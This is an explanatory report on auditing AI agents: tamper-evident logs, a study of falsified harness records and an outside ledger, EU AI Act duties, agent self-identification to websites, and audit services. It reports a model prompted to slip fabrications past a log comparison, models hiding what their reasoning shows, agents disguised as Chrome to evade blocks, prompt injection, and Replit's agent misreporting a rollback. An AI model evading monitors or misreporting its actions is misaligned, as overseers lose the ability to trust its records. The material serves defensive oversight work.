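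A chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check a single email. To connect that entry to a later checkpoint, the firm has to supply everything recorded in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. With four entries, the firm computes:

```
a = H(e1)    b = H(e2)    c = H(e3)    d = H(e4)
left  = H(a || b)         right = H(c || d)
root  = H(left || right)
```

The firm sends the root to an outside party as the checkpoint. To prove later that e3 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor e3 and two hashes, d and left. The auditor computes c from e3, then right from c and d, then the root from left and right, and compares the result with the checkpoint. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The firm can also use a similarly short list of hashes to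 prove that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged.

| Check that passes | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | The entries fit the stored hashes | Someone replaced the entire chain |
| Signature on an entry | The holder of a certain key signed this text | The text is false |
| Chain with an outside checkpoint | Nobody has changed the entries since the outside party received the checkpoint | Entries were false or missing before then |
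| Merkle proof | This entry is in the log that produced the root | The log lacks other entries |

These checks can establish that the log was not altered, but not that it is complete, as the two histories of March showed. They take few resources and are worth having, particularly against an administrator who wants to hide something after the event.

### What readers can tell from the agent's own record

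In *Hearsay*, the September 2026 study whose falsified records all passed their hash checks, Dai and colleagues also tested human and AI readers and a remedy. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks kept a log that the harness only added to, and one of these logs had a checksum that the harness computed itself. The other thirteen kept no such log.

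A language model did this reading and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit. No person rechecked these verdicts, so an error about one framework is possible. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

The 28 falsified records came from the coding agent aider, which the team modified to omit a model reply from its record in 14 runs and to add an invented sentence in the other 14. The harness's hash chains passed verification because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them.

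Even unmodified, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left information out of its records. It accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The records looked orderly and contained nothing false. Of 365 unaltered records from all the experiments, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. For an ordinary company, such gaps are probably a bigger worry than a deliberately dishonest harness, because nobody would think to look for them.

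Dai and colleagues tested what readers could learn from such records. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, eight based on real incidents and six from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Three AI models and a panel of people then read the records and tried to identify the fault the agent had been working on and to tell whether the researchers had altered the record. In each altered copy, the researchers had removed, changed or added one piece, for example by making a failed test appear to pass.

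| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, since models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But readers were much worse at noticing when a record had been altered. Gemini found the most altered records, mainly because it flagged so many records, altered or not. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick them out even with the original alongside, so readers would probably catch cruder alterations more often.

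Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both flagged more of the 14 records with invented sentences. Claude flagged all of them and DeepSeek flagged 11.

The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label which had support beyond the agent's own words. The share of quotations they labeled as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. A company can reasonably use a model to explain what went wrong in a run, but it shouldn't treat the model's confidence as a check on the log.

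### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

The remedy was a second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. It works in four steps:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply.
2. The sandbox logs every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. A process outside the harness's control stores both in a hash chain and has a public service timestamp the latest hash.
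4. After the run, a script compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Material found only in the ledger is an omission. Material found only in the record is an invention or a change.

The researchers fixed the comparison rules before starting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. They then altered 66 of the records, and the comparison found 64 of the alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for inventions and changes flagged none of the 84 original records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent itself had dropped calls.

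The zero is believable because the researchers fixed the rules in advance. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, the comparison found 109 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after they had seen those records and widened the exemptions. Most of the false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which doesn't reach the proxy because the harness never sends it back to the model. A company that builds such a comparison should expect to spend time adjusting it for each log format.

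The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get fabrications past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record got past the original rules. A one-line fix caught every attempt in the second round of 50, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from the harness Cline.

A harness can also pass a false result to both the model and the ledger. In 14 runs, the team changed the output of any failing test before it reached the model, so the false result also entered the ledger through the proxy. The sandbox had separately logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. This is good evidence for recording both the conversation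 with the model and the effects of its actions.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as the company that runs it. To check their own ledger, the researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. The study used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, five harnesses and a single operator. Its numbers may not apply to an office agent that works for hours across a dozen online services, where starting programs and changing local files are a small part of what the agent does.

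### Where to keep an independent record

For most agent products, the most useful independent records come from systems that the agent has to use anyway:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, a proxy for all model traffic | Requests, replies and proposed tool calls | Whether the action took effect |
| Sandbox | Programs, file changes and exit codes | What happens inside an online service |
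| Mail server or gateway | Recipient, attachment and delivery | Messages sent by another route |
| Payment system | Payee, amount and time | The user's original request |

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports. The paper allows the developer, a cloud platform or a separate operator to run the monitoring. The choice depends on whom the customer needs protection from. A customer in a dispute with the developer would rather have logs from its own mail server or bank than the developer's.

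The employer could check the expense agent's claims in the expense system's log and its emails in the mail server's log. The employer wouldn't need to record every model call to establish that the agent had submitted six claims and sent one email. The agent should have its own account or credential in each system, so that the employer can tell its actions from the employee's in these logs.

The extra code can be fairly small. Dai and colleagues needed about 230 lines besides standard components, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the team kept each version.

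The larger drawback is probably operational. If all model traffic passes through one gateway, an outage there stops the agent and a break-in exposes every prompt. Developers also have to close other routes to the model and the outside service. The researchers confined each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. Few companies can restrict an employee's laptop that tightly, so agents on company servers are easier to audit.

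### Reasoning in the log

Many harnesses also save the reasoning text the model writes before it acts. This text is useful to investigators because it may contain the first hint that a web page misled the agent or that the model misunderstood a request. But a line such as "the user has approved this" does not prove that the user approved anything. An outside ledger can confirm that the model wrote the line, but investigators need the authorization server's log to check whether the approval existed.

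The text may also leave out whatever determined the action. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help overseers are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling, when asked to, what their reasoning shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected.

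Visible reasoning is still worth keeping, and AISI does not think other methods can fully replace it yet. Worrying reasoning justifies an investigation, but its absence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and a company shouldn't use that absence to support a claim about what its agent did.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A coding assistant or expense agent is usually not high-risk, but it could become so if an employer used it to rank applicants.

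Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a specific list of minimum contents.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
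- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and the logs under their control, and requires deployers to monitor the system.

Both retention periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change them. Because the deployer's duty covers only logs "under its control", it may have very little to keep if the developer hosts the harness and the deployer can't export its logs. A customer that wants its own copy should ask for an export in the contract.

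These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

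Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*), describes what an AI system should be able to log and how to structure the information. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, but neither was finished. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the catalogue entry and sample text for the European draft, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.

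The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That would help an auditor check which agent ran. It might not be enough to check a promise about individual emails, since a log could show that an agent was doing its intended job without recording the permission granted for each message.

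Some of the wording in CEN's draft standard is promising. It counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so it could cover a missing approval as well as an action. It also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is broader than the usual meaning in discussions of hash chains. A vendor that advertises "log integrity" under this standard should have to show more than unchanged entries. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require a company to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause.

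Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission listed its first standard for high-risk AI in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, but it covers quality management. The logging standard is still a draft, so a vendor that claims its logs "comply with the EU standard" is relying on a text that could still change.

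### Privacy, storage and zero retention

A full log contains a copy of almost everything the agent handled, including customers' details, confidential drafts and sometimes passwords that a user pasted into the chat. It also records how each employee works. EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, so logging everything and keeping it forever is a bad way to meet an auditor's demands.

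Companies can avoid much of the conflict by choosing what to record based on the claim they want to support. To check policy P-7, an auditor needs each email's recipients and the hash of each attachment, but not the email bodies or the attachments themselves. The harness can also remove passwords and access tokens before it writes an entry, since no audit needs them in readable form.

Hashing personal data doesn't reliably hide it, because anyone can hash a list of known email addresses and look for a match. The harness should therefore add a secret random value r to the content c, log H(r || c), and store r and c together in a separate database. When the company has to delete the content, it deletes both from that database and leaves the log unchanged. The hash chain still verifies, and nobody can practically test guesses against the remaining hash. The auditor can see that the entry once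 had content but can no longer read it.

Role-based access limits which parts of the log each person can read. A support engineer may need only tool names and error messages, while a security investigator may need the content of one session. An auditor can receive selected entries with Merkle proofs instead of a copy of the whole log. Line managers usually need none of it. The system should also record who reads the log, because a person with access to everyone's prompts can do a lot of harm without changing any entries.

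Retention periods can differ by type of data. A firm might keep full content for 30 days and the short entries, with their hashes, for two years. It might also suspend deletion when a dispute begins. The Act's six-month minimum would be too short for some disputes. If a client complained in October about the email of 4 March, a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of the email left to examine.

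This division also limits storage costs. If an agent product makes a million tool calls a day and each entry takes 2 kilobytes, the entries take up 2 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. Model traffic is far larger because the harness typically resends the earlier conversation with every request. At 200 kilobytes per request, a million requests take up 200 gigabytes. A company can save most of that space by storing each repeated passage once, or by keeping full model traffic only for high-risk tasks.

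Zero-retention contracts, which require the model provider to delete prompts and replies as soon as it has processed them, create a harder conflict. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but it removes the provider's copy, which was the only check in Dai and colleagues' study on an operator who rewrites the ledger. The customer can run its own model gateway and send checkpoints to an outsider, which protects the ledger from later changes but not from a customer who falsifies it from the start.

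A signed receipt could close part of this gap. After each call, the provider would sign and return the time, a sequence number and a hash of the request and reply, then delete the content as promised. The customer would store the receipt with its own copy of the content. An auditor could use the receipt to confirm that the copy was genuine, and a jump from receipt 411 to receipt 413 would show that one was missing. The provider would need to store only the last number it had issued to each customer.

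## Telling users, other people and websites that an agent is acting

The hotel clerk who gets an email from the expense agent can't read the employer's logs, and the employee who sent the agent probably won't, so both need some information while the agent is working. The employee needs to know what the agent may do, is doing and has done. The clerk needs to know that software wrote the message. If the agent also visits the hotel's website, the site's operator may want to know that the visitor is software and whom it is acting for.

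Developers usually document an agent's actions better than the ways people can stop, reverse or challenge them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 6 made clear when someone could stop the agent before a consequential action, 2 covered recovery from a mistake, and 1 covered how an affected person could challenge an action. Products may have controls that their documents omit, so these counts measure only what was disclosed.

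### What the user should see

Before the task starts, a permission summary should list what the agent can access. For the expense task, it could show the limits of the batch the employee is approving, the receipts the agent can read, and when its access ends. The product should generate this summary from the limits it enforces, because a summary written separately may no longer match those limits after an update.

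A company that offers a privacy setting also promises users that it works. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over whether the setting that controls access to browsing history works in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. The suit dates from November, and no court has ruled on it.

Before a consequential step, the product should show the user a preview with the exact recipient, text, attachment or amount. The preview has to show the arguments the harness will send, not the model's description of them, because Jing's tests showed how an agent could get a harmless description approved and then run something else. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents they studied asked for approval only at high-risk steps, such as signing in or paying. Five, including OpenAI's Atlas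 browser and Opera Neon, offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Comet users had little chance to step in once they had sent a request.

A useful failure notice lists what took effect, what didn't, and what the user can still undo. Suppose the expense system goes down after the agent has submitted three of six claims. If the notice reads "I couldn't complete your request", the employee may resubmit all six and claim three of them twice. The facts should come from the affected system where possible. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and a status message from the database could have corrected that error.

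### Why a short list can inform more than a full trace

After the task, the user should get a history of what happened. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index showed detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the details of each tool call. More detail isn't always better for the user. Suppose the expense agent makes 60 tool calls, of which 53 read or search and seven change something. The employee would have to find those seven among 60 entries and several pages of reasoning. This list would do more for them:

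```
Submitted   6 claims, €842 in total      [view]  [withdraw]
Emailed     frontdesk@hotel.example      [view message]
Waiting     Itemised invoice from the hotel
Failed      Nothing
```

Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw one at a time, so people seem unlikely to read 60 log entries more carefully.

A short list can mislead too. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a summary can hide the decisive step, and that a system may write the explanation of its own actions. Ordinary code should therefore build the list from the tool calls and the outside services' confirmations. Each line should link to its log entry so that the investigator can open the full record of that action.

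The developer also has to decide what counts as consequential. Payments, messages, deletions and changes to shared files obviously do. Data leaving the company is easier to miss because it can look like reading, and a list that left out all "read" actions would not cover such cases. For example, an agent that follows a planted instruction might fetch a web page whose address contains a customer's account number, which would give the number to the page's owner.

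### What the law requires for other people

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which includes the duty to inform people that they are interacting with AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging duties for high-risk systems but not this duty. It also covers many more systems, because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

Under the first paragraph, the provider must design a system meant to interact directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. No notice is needed if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in that situation. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt. The information must be clear and arrive by the first interaction, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,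 whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Other paragraphs require providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and deployers to label deepfakes. Deployers must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

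The first paragraph seems to have been written with chatbots in mind, so it fits agents a little awkwardly. A voice agent that phones a restaurant to book a table clearly interacts with the person who answers. If an agent drafts an email and an employee reads it and presses "send", the employee is probably the one writing to the recipient. An agent that sends the email alone and handles the reply is closer to the voice agent. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 50, which can help with such cases but don't bind the courts.

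US states have narrower rules. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously isn't liable under the law. The law probably wouldn't apply to an agent that asks a hotel for an invoice, because the agent isn't trying to sell anything. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the consumer clearly asks. In certain high-risk interactions, members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked.

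### Who has to tell them

When a developer sells an agent to a deployer, each can assume that the other will tell people an agent is acting. Some of the 21 agents in the Index that have no documented default disclosure may still disclose, but a buyer can't count on it.

The EU rule puts the duty on the provider, which has to build the notice into the system. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, so a business customer can also be a provider. A bank that builds a branded phone agent on another company's platform may well qualify. California's rule applies to the person who uses the bot, and Utah's applies to the business dealing with the consumer.

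The safest arrangement is for the developer to switch the notice on by default and log any change to it, and for the contract to specify who is responsible for the wording. The developer can't write the whole notice because it doesn't know the deployer's staff or complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected outsiders may need to know only which action involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. For the hotel clerk, that fits into a footer:

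```
An AI agent sent this message for A. Moreau at Example Ltd.
To reach a person: travel@example.com    Reference: tx-19
```

The reference number lets the employer find the log entry if the clerk complains.

### What disclosure does to sales and trust

Disclosure can reduce sales, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by 79.7%.

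The calls followed a tight script, so the disclosed chatbot was as competent as the undisclosed one. But customers thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and they were curt with it. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Companies in the EU can't delay disclosure this way, because they must give the notice by the first interaction.

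The experiment is dated in one respect, because few of those customers had ever talked to a capable machine. Later results are more mixed. In *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that disclosure reduced customers' trust, and therefore their willingness to stay, when the service was important to them. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay. People may forgive a failure more easily when they know that a machine caused it.

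*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied job interviews with about 70,000 applicants. Those interviewed by an AI voice agent received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by human recruiters, with people making the hiring decisions in both groups. Both groups rated the experience about equally. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants want an interview, while most people who get a sales call didn't ask for one. That probably explains more of the difference between this result and Luo's than better technology does.

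Employees who let an agent write for them face a similar penalty. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. A company therefore has a selfish reason to tell clients first only if it expects them to find out anyway.

### How a website can recognise an agent

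A website can try to identify an agent by its user-agent string, IP address or cryptographic signature. The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove which program sent the request.

Even ordinary browsers include other browsers' names in their user-agent strings. According to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari", because many sites search the string for a familiar name and turn off features when they don't find it. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same code as Chrome, send Chrome's string much of the time. An agent may send Chrome's string to hide that it is an agent, or only to make the page work.

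A developer can publish the ranges of internet addresses its agents use, so that a site can check whether a request carrying an agent's name came from one of them. This is harder to fake than the name alone, because an impostor can't easily exchange data with the site from an address it doesn't control. The method works for agents that run on the developer's servers, but not for those that run in a browser on the user's laptop, because their requests come from the user's home or office connection.

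With a signed request, the site doesn't need to rely on the address. The internet standard RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, defines how to sign parts of a web request, and a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth applies it to agents. A signed request to the hotel's site could look like this, with the long line wrapped:

```
GET /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
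Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 created=1780000000;expires=1780000300;
                 keyid="k7";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:dGhpcyBpcyBh...:
```

It works in five steps:

1. The developer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own site, here agent.example.
2. For each request, the agent's software writes out the parts it wants to sign. Here these are the name of the site it is visiting ("@authority"), the address of the developer's site, and the settings in Signature-Input, including the times when the signature starts and expires.
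3. The software signs this text with the private key and adds the result to the request.
4. The hotel's site fetches the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.
5. The site checks that the signature hasn't expired, then decides whether to serve the page, limit the agent or refuse.

A valid signature shows that someone with agent.example's private key signed a request to hotel.example, and that the signature's five-minute limit has not passed. The signature in the example doesn't cover the page address or the contents of a form, so someone who intercepted the request could attach the signature to a request for a different page on the same site until it expired. For a booking, the developer should also sign the method, the full address and a hash of the contents. The site can reject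 repeated requests if each signature includes a number that the agent uses only once.

Even then, the signature identifies only the software's origin. It doesn't show which user sent the agent, whether that user agreed to a €400 room, or whether the agent is following instructions planted on another page. The hotel would need separate evidence of the user's authorization, such as the delegation token South and colleagues propose, or a confirmation from the user on the hotel's own page.

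Signing is harder to secure in a browser than on a developer's own servers, because anyone who installs the browser can extract a private key shipped inside it. A browser like Comet would need a separate key for each device or a server that signs on its behalf.

### Few agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published both stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that sites could use for verification. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's with home or local IP addresses. One, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. The documentation for 16 didn't clearly state how the agent reached websites or treated their rules. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

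These figures describe the market on 31 December 2025, the snapshot date given in AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. ChatGPT agent has been retired, and none of the other 29 was signing at that date. Signing is now easier for developers to add. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud business began offering Web Bot Auth in a browser tool for agents, as a way to face fewer CAPTCHAs. But Amazon told reporters that Muse, which Meta released in September 2026 in one of this year's largest launches, doesn't identify itself while browsing, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

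### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's retail business has been in a dispute with Perplexity since 2025 over whether the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser must identify itself. The agent can log in to a shopper's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. In a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon says that it blocked Comet in August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

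Amazon argues that it can't protect customers from an agent it can't identify. Security researchers had shown that prompt injections could make Comet leak data, and a hijacked agent in a customer's account could place orders. Amazon also complains that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't let shoppers add an item to an existing delivery. The company compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

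Perplexity answers that the agent belongs to the user. In a post copied by Sneos (2025), the company wrote that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you", with the user's own credentials, permissions and rights, and that companies have no right to discriminate between users by their choice of AI. Educated Guesswork makes a better version of this argument. People already choose browsers, screen readers and ad blockers without asking each site, and if a site's terms could require a particular kind of software, they could also ban ad blockers. Amazon's interests also differ from the shopper's, since it sells places in its search results and an agent can ignore them.

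The security argument for identification seems stronger to an outsider than the argument that agents worsen the shopping experience. A customer who sends Comet to Amazon has presumably accepted a different experience, but can't consent on behalf of a seller who loses money to a fraudulent order.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It relied on a 2016 decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that decision let a platform revoke an outside company's access even where users had shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The appeals court suspended the order a week later, before it took effect,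 according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the reasoning. The law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges held that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that on the evidence so far, shoppers rather than Perplexity were accessing Amazon, through their own computers. The court limited its ruling to the hacking laws and to these facts, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

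Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing case. Constantin reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity's role matters because the August ruling depended on who was accessing the store. No court has yet decided whether Amazon can require agents to identify themselves to use its store.

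If Amazon won on contract law, shoppers could also face legal risk, because they, like Perplexity, have agreed to Amazon's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that ordinary browsing could become legally risky if people had to check every site's rules first. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly.

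### Why an honest agent may be the one that gets blocked

A site can ask an agent that identifies itself to stay away by adding a line to robots.txt, a file in which many sites list the automated visitors they don't want. In November 2025 Amazon added "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live web pages, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). A program can ignore the file. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports a test in which ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when the file disallowed it and also when it met a block page, with no further attempts under another name.

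To block an agent that looks like Chrome, the site has to infer from the agent's behavior that it is software. This takes work, and the site turns away a paying customer each time it mistakes a person for an agent. Developers can see that if they identify their agent, they lose access to the site, while a rival that doesn't can keep its customers shopping there, at least until the site notices.

Websites can sometimes detect agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon blocked Muse in September, although Amazon says the agent didn't identify itself, and Cloudflare's system recognised the undeclared Perplexity crawlers as bots. But an undisclosed agent still gets a period of access that a disclosed one doesn't, and Comet's 24-hour workaround suggests that a determined developer can extend that period.

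A signature makes an honest agent easier to block as well as easier to trust, so developers have little reason to sign if a site refuses every agent. Better signatures won't change this. Sites would have to give identified agents something in return. They could let signed agents skip CAPTCHAs and read public product pages, and ask the customer to confirm a purchase on the site's own checkout page. The signature would identify the software, and the confirmation would establish that the customer agreed to the order, which a signature alone can't do.

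## How an outside audit is carried out

A customer can't independently check whether a person approved every external email in March, because the evidence is in the firm's own systems. Someone has to examine it on the customer's behalf, whereas a website can check an agent's signature by itself in milliseconds. Vendors call this examination an audit, but they also use the word for services that don't involve examining any emails.

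### Four services sold as audits

| Service | What the outsider examines | What a good result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's processes, such as access reviews and risk assessments | How the agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls meant for agents, together with tests of the agent | How the agent behaves with other tools or settings |
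| Adversarial testing | Whether testers can make the product misbehave | That other attacks would fail, or that the firm kept a promise last month |
| Verification of a claim | Whether internal records support a particular statement | Anything outside the statement's scope and period |

A SOC 2 report, which Anthropic offers to Claude Code customers, always covers security. The audited company can add areas such as confidentiality and privacy. It also chooses which systems the report covers, so a buyer should first check that the agent is included. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including assigning responsibility and assessing risks. A firm could satisfy both and still send tx-23 to the press,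 because neither examination normally involves matching emails with grants.

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance for agents. It is closer to what most buyers want to know, since the auditor tests the agent and examines risks such as unsafe tool calls. If a customer later connects a payment tool, the auditor won't have tested the agent with that tool.

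The Trajectory Labs attacks on Claude Code and Codex were adversarial tests, which can reveal weaknesses that a review of documents would miss. But an auditor can settle whether an assurance about the past is true only by checking it against internal records, so that service matters most for the claims discussed here.

### Can anyone audit the claim?

Accountants use a standard called ISAE 3000 to check statements other than financial accounts. Zhao explains that before accepting an engagement, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence for a conclusion. Zhao adapts the standard to agents by treating the policy and its version as the criteria, the agent's actions over a period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence.

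Under the standard, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The agent asks before risky actions" isn't reliable in this sense, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether, for example, a calendar invitation to a client is risky. A list of the tools and recipients that need approval solves this problem, provided the company doesn't leave out the actions its agent handles badly.

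Missing evidence can also end an engagement early. If the firm has deleted its grant log for January, the auditor cannot support a claim about approvals in that month. The auditor should then propose a different period or decline, preferably before the firm has paid for several weeks of work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI developers, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of advanced AI and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to audits of that risk, but a much weaker one to P-7, since auditors already know how to check whether an email had a grant.

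### One engagement, from scope to verified fix

Suppose the firm with the document agent hires an auditor in April. They agree that the auditor will check for violations of policy P-7, version 3, from 1 to 31 March, and test whether the approval control works now. These are separate questions, because a control that works in April may have been off in March, and a month without violations may only mean that nobody attempted one.

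The identity team then exports the grant log and the mail team exports the delivery log, both directly to the auditor, so that the team responsible for the agent can't edit them first. The auditor also gets the agent's own log, its configuration, a test copy of the product and time with the people who administer it. An export can accidentally leave out records, for example because someone chose the wrong time zone, so the auditor compares its totals with those in the live systems.

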